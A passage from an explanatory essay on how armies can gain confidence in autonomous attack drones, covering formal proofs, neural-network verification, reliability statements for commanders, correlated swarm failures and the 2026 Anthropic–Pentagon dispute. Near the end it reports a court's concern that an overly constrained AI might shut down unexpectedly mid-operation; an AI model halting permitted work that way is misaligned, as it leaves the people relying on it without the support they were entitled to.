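where $S$ is the specification and $E$ the environment model. It doesn't matter how often each $x$ occurs. A condition that comes up once in a million flights needs no more evidence than a common one, provided that it is in $E$.

### A drone that stays in its zone

Suppose the drone must stay within 500 metres of a straight road. Once a second, a small program checks its distance from the road. At 470 metres or more, the program flies the drone back towards the road at 20 metres per second. At less than 470 metres, the rest of the software may fly it in any direction at up to 20 metres per second. In the environment model, the wind can change at any moment but never pushes the drone at more than 10 metres per second.

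The proof has two cases. If the drone is less than 470 metres from the road, it can get at most 20 + 10 = 30 metres further away in the next second, so it stays inside the zone. If it is between 470 and 500 metres away, it flies back at 20 metres per second against a wind of at most 10, so it ends the second at least 10 metres closer to the road. A drone that begins any second inside the zone therefore ends that second inside it, so a drone that starts inside the zone never leaves.

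Testers could not get this result by trying winds one at a time. Even if the wind blew only directly towards or away from the road, in whole metres per second, and changed once a second, a one-minute flight could have more than $10^{79}$ different wind patterns.

If the wind reaches 12 metres per second, a drone at 469 metres flying outward at full speed will be at 501 metres one second later, though the program then brings it back. In a wind of 25 metres per second, the drone heads for the road at 20 metres per second but still drifts away from it at 5, so after a minute it is 300 metres further out. The proof's assumption about the wind no longer holds, although the proof itself contains no mistake. Turning back earlier would allow for somewhat stronger winds, but no margin is enough once the wind is faster than the drone.

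The proof also assumes that the drone's measured position is accurate. If an enemy spoofs its satellite navigation so that the measured position is 300 metres closer to the road than the true position, the program will keep the measured position within 500 metres of the road while the drone flies up to 800 metres from it. After a proof like this, testers can concentrate on checking whether its assumptions hold.

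### A kernel and a helicopter

One of the best-known proofs about practical software concerns seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the core of an operating system and keeps other programs apart. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a team took about two person-years to design and write seL4 and another 11 to prove that it meets its specification. A program called a proof assistant checked the proof, which is about 480,000 lines long. Further proofs show that, on a suitably configured system, one program cannot change another's data without permission.

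DARPA used seL4 in HACMS, a programme to make military vehicles harder to hack. At the start, a red team of professional hackers took control of a quadcopter in flight. They could also have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter or sent it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Engineers then rebuilt the software of both aircraft in compartments that seL4 kept separate. The red team had six weeks to attack again, with all the source code and administrator rights in the compartment that ran the camera software. They could destroy the camera software but could not break out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

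In February 2017 the helicopter flew a course by itself while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The safety pilot never touched the controls. Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team announced that hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed to break into the quadcopter.

This is good evidence that a proof can cover novel conditions. The engineers had no list of the red team's attacks and didn't need one, because seL4's proof covers any program that might run in the camera compartment. Testing the helicopter against a thousand known viruses would not have shown that it could withstand a new one.

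The engineers proved much less about the rest of the aircraft. The helicopter's networking code was ordinary C. They wrote its communications code in a language that prevents many kinds of software crash but does not guarantee that the code is correct. Their argument that the whole aircraft was secure was partly informal, and they left out radio jamming and attacks by someone with physical access to the hardware.

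Even the kernel's proof depends on unproved assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the correctness of about 340 lines of low-level code, 1,200 lines of startup code, and the hardware. The proof does not cover a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. seL4's developers also warn that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture.

Experience with CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, suggests that such warnings deserve attention. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Researchers who stress-tested C compilers reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues report that CompCert's bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. In the proved part, six processor-years of testing found none of the errors that appeared in every other compiler.

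An attack drone would benefit less from this approach than the helicopter did. The camera software was the weakest part of the HACMS aircraft, but the engineers could let it fail because safe flight did not depend on it. In an attack drone, the image recogniser would probably run in the compartment that held the camera software. seL4 could stop a hacked or faulty recogniser from interfering with the rest of the drone, but could not stop it from selecting the wrong truck as a target.

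### Which neural networks a verifier can handle

Engineers can also prove properties of learned components, because a trained network is a fixed calculation. In many networks, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it is not (the unit is "off"). A network with 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off units, or about $10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one.

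A verifier avoids most of this work by calculating limits on each unit's value. Suppose a unit computes $2a - b$, where $a$ lies between 1 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 1. The result must lie between 1 and 4, so the unit is always on and the verifier can ignore the case where it is off. These limits become looser over many layers. If they are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

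An early success was *Reluplex* (2017), which presented a verifier that could handle prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a relative of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse. Each has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and five outputs, one for each piece of advice. Engineers can therefore write a useful specification in numbers, for example that the network must never advise "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

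Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a contest held in July 2026. The table gives some results for the winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| What the verifier had to prove | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
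|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu's advice meets a rule over a range of flight conditions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| The label of a photograph survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| The label of an indoor object survives a tiny camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| The label of a small picture survives tiny changes (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
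| The label of a traffic sign survives small changes | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three of the tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question. Some of those questions had originally taken days, and some runs had never finished. α,β-CROWN also proved 66 of 72 properties of an object detector, the kind of network a drone might use, although the detector was a cut-down version that processed images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

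Size alone is no longer the main obstacle. α,β-CROWN left 77 questions open on the vision transformers, a newer type of network, even though they had fewer than a thousandth as many parameters as the largest network. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions. But the test excluded most questions with known counterexamples, so it might not expose a verifier that wrongly claimed a proof. The traffic-sign networks lacked the property in at least 36 of 45 cases, even though two of the three classified over 95% of German test signs correctly.

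Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, and the winner did so once. seL4's developers produced a proof that a separate program can check, but most of these tools do not yet do this. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

### No formula for a civilian vehicle

The specification for ACAS Xu covers whole ranges of flight conditions, but those for the image networks are much narrower. They require the network's output to stay the same when each pixel of a particular picture changes slightly. For the indoor objects, the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A metal cage on a pickup changes the picture far more than that, so a proof of this kind does not cover it.

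Such a proof does not even show that the original answer was right. If the drone mistakes an ambulance for a supply truck, a verifier might prove that the drone makes the same mistake for every pixel change within the limit.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe state-of-the-art networks of this kind that sort small colour pictures into ten classes. For changes of up to 2 parts in 255 to each colour value, the best network labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and the label was proven to hold under those changes for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the corresponding network labelled 57.2% correctly, with a proof for 35.5%. Even the first guarantee leaves out about a third of the pictures, which is too many for an army that wants at most one unintended engagement in 10,000.

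The brigade would like to prove that the drone never attacks a civilian vehicle. To do this, a verifier would need a formula that determines whether any given grid of pixels shows a civilian vehicle. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could install it in the drone in place of the recogniser.

Some categories, such as "combatant" and "surrendering", depend on what people are doing and intend to do, which a camera may not show. A man with raised hands may be surrendering or signalling to a driver. Two trucks may look identical although one carries ammunition and the other carries flour. If a lawful target and an unlawful one can produce the same picture, better mathematics cannot produce a program that classifies both correctly from that picture alone.

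Researchers can partly avoid the problem by connecting the recogniser to a second network that generates pictures from a few numbers. They then prove something about every picture the generator can make from a given range of those numbers. In one of the contest's examples, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether another network estimates the distance correctly. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 claims, proving 8 and refuting 12.

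This allows much larger changes than a few brightness levels, and an army could use it to check pickups from many angles. But the proof covers only the pickups that the generator can produce. If the generator's training pictures contained no cages, the proof would probably not cover them.

### A proof as evidence for a probability

Engineers may still doubt a proof, because the specification or an assumption could be wrong. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby suggested expressing this doubt as a probability that the component is imperfect, meaning that it would fail at some point in use. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood explain how to combine this probability with test results.

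Suppose a system has a complex channel A and a simple channel B, and fails only if both fail. Testers have measured how often A fails. B is simple enough that engineers can argue from analysis that it is perfect. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

$$P(\text{A and B both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B is imperfect})$$

Multiplication is valid here because whether B is imperfect does not depend on whether the present input is hard for A. It would be wrong to multiply the failure rates of two tested channels, because both may fail on the same hard inputs.

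For example, suppose the drone's ordinary flight software tries to leave the permitted zone on at most 1 flight in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the proved program guarding the boundary is imperfect. The drone then leaves the zone on at most 1 flight in 100,000. Testers would need about 3,000 flights without an attempt to leave to support the figure for the flight software, but about 300,000 flights to demonstrate 1 in 100,000 by testing the whole drone.

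The 1 in 100 is hard to justify because nobody can count how often this particular program turns out to be imperfect. The figure is an expert's judgement, much like the starting confidence in conservative Bayesian inference. An expert who is too optimistic about A may also be too optimistic about B. Suppose the expert gives equal odds to two possibilities. In one, A fails once in 10,000 flights and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. In the other, the figures are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Multiplying the average for A by the average for B gives about 2.5 failures per 10,000 flights, but the correct average is 5.

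A mistake in the requirements can defeat both channels. Burns and Littlewood consider software that must act before a deadline. If the deadline is too late for stable flight, both channels can meet it and the aircraft can still crash. Similarly, an officer who enters the wrong map coordinates gives both of the drone's channels the wrong zone.

The method also needs a channel B simple enough to be perfect. A boundary check qualifies, but a second image recogniser would not, so the multiplication does little to bound the probability of an attack on the wrong vehicle inside the zone.

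### When AI writes the proof

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that verified software has remained rare mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand. This is changing quickly. The paper found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex get better results than elaborate systems built specially for writing proofs. One of those specialised systems, also from 2026, had proved about a third of some 11,900 test theorems. *Vero* (2026) studies whether AI agents can build whole collections of verified software, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) studies whether they can fix real-world bugs with machine-checked proofs.

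AI is also writing the verifiers. The runner-up in the 2026 contest was Vibecheck, which two researchers built with Claude Code in two months. It scored 2,279 points in the main track against the winner's 2,344, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

An army can use a proof written by an AI without trusting the AI, because a proof assistant checks each step mechanically and rejects any that don't follow. This makes writing proofs a better use of AI than most others in safety work, where somebody has to judge whether a plausible answer is correct.

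However, the checker does not establish whether the proof is about the right property. Suppose an AI proves that the drone never attacks outside its permitted zone, but the software treats a missing map file as a zone without limits. The proof is valid, but a drone with no map can attack anywhere. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes writing the specification and constructing the proof as separate tasks that both take immense human effort, and it automates only the proof. AI can help draft specifications and look for gaps in them, but someone who understands the mission has to judge whether the result is what the army wants and whether a wind limit of 10 metres per second is realistic.

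Making proofs easier to produce would help most when a weapon's software is updated often, because each update restarts the count of engagements without an error. If the boundary check runs in its own compartment, the proof about the boundary still holds after engineers retrain the recogniser. If they change the boundary check itself, they can run the old proof against the new code, see which steps fail and have an AI repair them, perhaps within a day.

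### What to prove about the jammed drone

The drone functions that are easiest to prove correct are also among its most important. HACMS engineers proved that two programs work correctly: a geofence, which keeps the aircraft inside a set area, and a program that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. An army could prove, for example, that the drone's arming logic allows an attack only if the drone is inside its zone, its time limit has not passed, it has permission, it has received no order to abort, and the recogniser reports a military truck.

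A proof is useful even though these five yes-or-no conditions have only 32 combinations, because the sequence of events matters too. An abort command might arrive just after the software has checked for one, or while the computer is restarting. Testers could easily miss such a moment, but a proof can cover every possible sequence of events.

In communications, much depends on which statement engineers choose to prove. The HACMS engineers proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message without valid credentials, and that any valid message that reached it would eventually take effect. They could not prove that a message would arrive, because an enemy can jam it. A proof that the attack drone obeys abort orders is therefore of little use once jamming begins. It would be more useful to prove that, however the enemy jams the link, the drone breaks off if it has received no valid message for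 ten seconds, unless the commander gave permission before launch to continue.

Proofs about these functions still hold in many situations that nobody foresaw.

| Something nobody planned for | Does the proof that the drone stays in its zone still hold? |
|---|---|
| Civilians weld cages onto their pickups | Yes, because the boundary check does not use the recogniser |
| A new virus takes over the camera software | Yes, if the kernel keeps the boundary check separate |
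| A new jammer cuts the link to the operator | Yes, because the boundary check needs no link |
| A new device feeds the drone a false position | No, because the proof assumes a correct position |
| The wind is stronger than the model allows | No |
| Shrapnel damages the computer | No, because the proof assumes working hardware |

This is a stronger guarantee than any number of trials could provide for the same functions, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* suggests that engineers can now build systems on seL4 for less than the cost of traditional testing. A proved boundary also reliably keeps the drone off the evacuation road. But if a family in a caged pickup turns onto the supply road, they are inside the zone, and whether the drone attacks them depends on the recogniser.

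## What confidence a commander can be given

The commander of the jammed drone has to decide before launch whether it may attack after it loses its link. The testers may have hundreds of flights, a month of simulation and a proof about the drone's boundary, but the commander may have only ten minutes to consider this evidence.

Commanders make similar decisions about people all the time. Under mission command, they state an intent and let subordinates decide how to carry it out. The U.S. Army's mission command manual illustrates this with General Grant's orders to Sherman in 1864, which set the aim of breaking up a Confederate army and left the campaign plan to Sherman. The Army bases the practice on seven principles, including competence, trust, shared understanding and risk acceptance.

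A commander has usually watched a lieutenant make decisions in training and can explain why the supply road matters. If the road is full of refugees, the lieutenant will probably realise the order no longer makes sense, and can radio the commander if in doubt. The drone has only a zone, a time limit and a list of target types, and jamming blocks radio contact. The commander therefore needs to know before launch where the drone is likely to go wrong.

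### What "99% reliable" would hide

Suppose the drone has made 300 trial attacks, none of them unintended. The failure-free bound then puts the rate of unintended attacks below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A manufacturer might shorten this to "99% reliable".

The tests of the drone provide evidence only against failure rates above 1%. The true rate could be 1 in 110 or 1 in a million, but a commander might mistake 1% for a measured rate. The figure also leaves out missed targets, although the drone ignores about one truck in ten.

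The bigger problem is that the two roads carry different traffic. If the trials followed the supply road's mix of vehicles, the drone passed about 333 enemy trucks and 18 civilian vehicles while making its 300 attacks. It attacked none of the 18, which shows with 95% confidence only that it attacks fewer than about 15% of civilian vehicles. Even at 15%, fewer than 1% of its attacks on the supply road would be unintended, because civilian vehicles are scarce there. On the evacuation road, where 60% of the vehicles are civilian, about one attack in five would be unintended, so trials that support the "99%" figure for the supply road cannot rule out a figure of about 80% for the evacuation road.

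### A statement for one drone

A more useful statement would tell the commander where the figure applies and what could make it wrong. For this invented drone, it might read:

> Software version 12 made 300 trial attacks on a range road in June and July, and none was unintended. On a road with the same mix of traffic, fewer than about 1 attack in 100 should be unintended (95% confidence). The trials do not support a lower figure. All trials took place in daylight, without snow. About 95% of the vehicles were military trucks and only 18 were civilian, so the figure does not apply to roads with more civilian traffic. Testers also flew the drone past a truck with a red cross 200 times, and it never attacked. In simulation, it recognised red crosses less well in low sun. In live flights, the decline began when the sun was 15° above the horizon, so the drone is not cleared for launch when the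 sun is below 20°. Engineers have proved that the drone stays in its zone and stops attacking when its time runs out, provided that its position and clock are correct and the wind stays below 10 metres per second. They have proved nothing about which vehicles it selects. Nobody has tested the drone near people on foot, near vehicles with added cages or nets, or against an enemy who has studied it. This statement no longer applies if anyone changes the software, if the enemy spoofs satellite navigation, if clearly more than 1 vehicle in 20 is civilian, if new vehicles or disguises appear, or if the drone makes an unintended attack.

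A commander who plans 40 attacks can use the first paragraph to estimate the risk. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of the 40 will be unintended is about one in three. The true chance may be much lower, but the trials have not shown that it is. Neither the statement nor the American requirement of "sufficient confidence" settles whether such a risk is acceptable.

The last two paragraphs may be the most useful because the brigade can act on them. Testers who finished in July cannot know that cages appeared in September, but a reconnaissance pilot who filmed the road that morning might know about them. A commander should also treat anything unusual on the road as untested, even if it isn't on the list.

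### Whether people act on stated limits

Experiments suggest that it can help to show users how a system's confidence changes with conditions, rather than only its overall reliability. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with a neural-network decision aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change as conditions changed. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls, were better at judging the aid's accuracy, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

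An overall reliability figure is still better than none. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people a simulated task with an aid that identified friendly soldiers by their transponders. When the aid returned "unknown", the target could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The experimenters told half the participants how reliable the aid was. When its reliability changed, those participants adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than the others did.

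Explaining a system's weaknesses can also lead people to trust it too much. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, asked people to find camouflaged soldiers in pictures with the help of an imperfect aid. After seeing it make mistakes, people distrusted even a reliable aid. If they knew why it might make mistakes, they trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. A commander who reads that the drone can miss red crosses when the sun is low may likewise feel that its faults are now understood, and trust it too much when the sun is high.

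People in all three experiments made repeated decisions, and the pilots could notice when a response wasn't working. But a commander who launches a drone into jamming may never find out what it hit. Armies could test their own reliability statements in a small study, for example by giving 40 officers either "99% reliable" or the full version and asking which of ten described roads they would launch on. If officers given the full version still chose the evacuation road, that version would need rewriting.

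Overconfidence may be a bigger problem further up the chain of command. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* is an interview with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The interview's introduction says the real risks lie less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much. A dashboard is the most likely place for a figure like "99%" to appear without the conditions under which it was measured.

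### The argument behind the statement

An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind the statement so that others can check it. In Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme, the writers start with a main claim and break it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Here the main claim is that at most 1 attack in 100 on the supply road in daylight will be unintended. It depends on the smaller claims that the testers noticed every failure, the trial traffic matched traffic on the road, the brigade's drones run version 12, and the drone stays in its zone. There is a proof of the last claim, but the claim about traffic rests on reconnaissance video that may be a month old.

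The writers also list reasons to doubt the case, which Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters. Some suggest that a claim is false, such as a report that the drone attacked a tractor last week. Others weaken the support for a claim that may still be true. If all 300 attacks turn out to have used the same six trucks, the failure rate may well be below 1%, but the trials are much weaker evidence for it.

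A list of the weakest claims would probably help the commander more than a single level of confidence in all four smaller claims combined. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each claim, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%. At 80% each, it falls to 41%, and few reviewers could explain why they chose 90% over 80%. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this kind of calculation as very much a research topic, and the Department of Defense's guidebook also lists it as a difficulty.

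Assurance cases can fail badly when the people who write them already believe the conclusion. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they produced the documents without doing the analysis that might have revealed the danger.

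Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, recommend an approach that would make this mistake harder to make. They would call a system dependable only to the extent that people have tried as hard as possible to show that it isn't, and failed. They write that current practice is to do the least testing that can support a pass. A commander could ask how long an independent team spent trying to make the drone attack the wrong vehicle, and how often the team succeeded.

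### Limits that help whatever the failure rate is

A commander who doesn't know how often the drone attacks civilian vehicles can still reduce how many it meets. Suppose $n$ drones with one warhead each search for $t$ hours, and each meets $c$ civilian vehicles per hour. If a drone attacks such a vehicle with unknown probability $f$, the expected number of attacks on civilian vehicles is at most

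$$n \times c \times t \times f$$

and it can never exceed $n$, because each drone can attack only once.

One plan sends 10 drones for 30 minutes to a stretch of road where each drone encounters six civilian vehicles an hour. Another sends four drones for 15 minutes to a stretch farther from town, where each drone encounters two an hour.

| Chance of attacking a civilian vehicle | Most such attacks to expect, 10 drones near town | Most to expect, 4 drones farther out |
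|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 10 (every drone) | 1 |

The smaller plan has a fifteenth as many encounters with civilian vehicles, without anyone learning more about $f$. But it also has only a fifth of the search time, so it will probably find fewer trucks. The shorter search reduces encounters by a factor of five, and the quieter stretch of road reduces them by a further factor of three. Of these two changes, only the choice of road can improve the ratio of unintended attacks to intended ones.

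Limits on area and time are especially dependable because simple software can enforce them, and engineers can prove that it does. A limit on target type is weaker because the image recogniser has to enforce it, but allowing attacks only on tanks should still help, since few civilian vehicles look like tanks. The drone can also carry a monitor that switches to a simple fallback controller and breaks off the attack, though only when the monitor detects a problem.

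*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) focuses on the damage a weapon could do before a person can intervene. If a supervised weapon starts attacking the wrong targets, an operator may stop it after one or two attacks. Without supervision, the weapon could continue until it runs out of ammunition. Two weapons with the same failure rate can therefore carry very different risks. A drone with one warhead and a 15-minute limit is much less worrying than a ship that can fire 90 missiles.

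### When twenty drones make the same mistake

An average failure rate can hide the worst outcomes. Scharre warns that a fault in one autonomous weapon may be present in every weapon of the same type. Suppose a brigade launches 20 drones per mission, each with an average failure rate of 1%. The failures might be independent, or each drone might fail 0.1% of the time on ordinary days, while on one day in a hundred the enemy uses a decoy that fools each drone 90% of the time.

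| | Independent failures | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate per drone | 1% | 1% |
| Missions with at least one failure | 18% | 3% |
| Missions with ten or more failures | About 1 in 600 trillion | 1% |

The swarm with the shared weakness looks safer most of the time. It completes 97% of its missions without a failure, compared with 82% for the other swarm. But on one mission in a hundred, it attacks about 18 wrong targets, possibly within minutes.

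Swarm trials therefore provide less evidence than the number of attacks suggests. If the 300 trial attacks came from 15 missions of 20 drones, on different days, the testers sampled only 15 days. There is an 86% chance that none of the 15 was a decoy day. At 95% confidence, the testers could rule out only conditions that make the swarm fail on more than about 18% of days. Testing one drone a day for 300 days would give much better evidence about shared weaknesses, but it would take most of a year.

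A commander can limit the damage by launching in waves. If two drones go first and a reconnaissance drone films what they hit, the other 18 can stay on the ground if something looks wrong. This takes time and may warn the enemy. Equipping the drones with differently trained recognisers could also help, but they may still misidentify the same good decoy.

### Soldiers are not tested like this either

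Armies trust recruits with rifles without first testing them in 30,000 engagements. Tate and Sparrow point out that nobody tries to demonstrate that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian, but an autonomous system may need convincing evidence that it never will. This can look like a double standard, and a harmful one if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the soldier.

People make serious mistakes. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes one from Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, elite soldiers with air support and working radios. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers.

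Such mistakes are not especially rare. In *Who Goes There*, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1993) attributed about 24% of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire. But this share is not a failure rate per decision, because nobody counted how often soldiers considered firing and correctly held back. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends comparing autonomous systems with human standards, but acknowledges that suitable standards may not exist. An army could measure a human benchmark by sending pilots past the same 300 staged vehicles as the drone. The pilots might well do worse than the drone, especially after ten hours without sleep.

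Even then, the comparison would hold only for vehicles that somebody staged. Armies can also expect people to cope with novel conditions because people do so all their lives. A pilot who has never seen a caged pickup has seen families in pickups, and can work out why a family near the front might want a cage. Nobody has comparable experience of how the drone's recogniser performs in novel conditions.

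People's mistakes also vary more than those of drones with the same software, though people can share mistakes too. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same system, and in Ramos's platoon several observers were wrong together. Software is easier to correct once engineers find a fault, because one update can fix every drone, whereas an army has to retrain its pilots one by one.

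The objection is a good argument against demanding near-perfection from a drone that replaces a fallible pilot, but it does little to justify skipping tests of unfamiliar vehicles and of failures shared by many drones, where drones differ most from pilots.

### Whether to delegate

Ramos would keep people in charge of lethal decisions in close ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that no amount of data or computing power can give AI the judgement to tell which. If Ramos is right, no number of successful trials could justify delegating these decisions to AI in a city street. But such a permanent limit is hard to establish from the failures of present systems, which have been improving quickly. A more modest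 version of the argument, that armies should wait until somebody has shown that the weapon is reliable enough, doesn't require any claim about what AI will never do.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, took a position of this kind in a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Its contracts excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and engage targets with no human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on reliability. He objected to using today's systems without proper oversight, but did not rule out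 later use.

The Pentagon's reply was mostly about who should decide how it uses Claude. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, asked to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" and said no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*. Parnell also said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.

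In an interview described in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. His examples included a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond and a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions for cases like the missile, but that nobody could predict every use the military would need over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

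Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, but on September 25 an appeals court upheld the other in a 2-1 vote, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority cited the danger that overly constrained AI might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. This is also a reliability concern, because soldiers can be killed when a weapon stops working.

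The courts ruled on whether the designations were lawful, so their decisions don't settle how reliable such AI is. Neither Amodei's statement nor Parnell's demand included a failure rate or a set of test conditions. The dispute was also about large general-purpose models, and a small image recogniser on a drone might be better or worse at this one task. The two sides seem closest to agreement on weapons like Michael's missile defence, where targets are distinctive and few civilians are nearby.

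The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a method for expanding from such cases, which it calls task-based certification and compares to the way people earn qualifications during training. Officials approve a system for a few tasks, add others as evidence accumulates, and withhold approval for tasks that lack enough evidence. They might first approve the drone for attacks on armoured vehicles in an area without civilians, then for the supply road after 300 attacks without error, and never for the evacuation road.

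Approving the drone separately for each task fits the evidence better than a single decision to trust or ban it, because each approval has its own conditions. But an enemy who learns the conditions can exploit them by sending supplies down the evacuation road. Commanders will then want officials to widen the approval just when there is least evidence for doing so. Officials could also approve a task that looks like one the drone performs well but differs in a way that affects the recogniser.

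Others would accept an unmeasured risk because waiting also leads to deaths. NDU Press (2017) warned that adversaries might deploy fully autonomous weapons without the limits the United States places on its own. The Pentagon is also moving quickly, and its new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to a memo that Vincent obtained.

A commander can at least estimate the numbers that determine how much the harm from waiting should count. Suppose the drone would make 100 attacks and save two soldiers' lives each month, and each unintended attack would kill two people. The drone would then save more people than its unintended attacks killed if fewer than 1 attack in 100 were unintended. The laws of war do not let a commander simply trade soldiers' lives against civilians', but the comparison gives a sense of scale. On the supply road, the 300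 clean trials are just enough to support that figure. On the evacuation road, the same trials cannot rule out 20 unintended attacks a month, which would kill 40 people.
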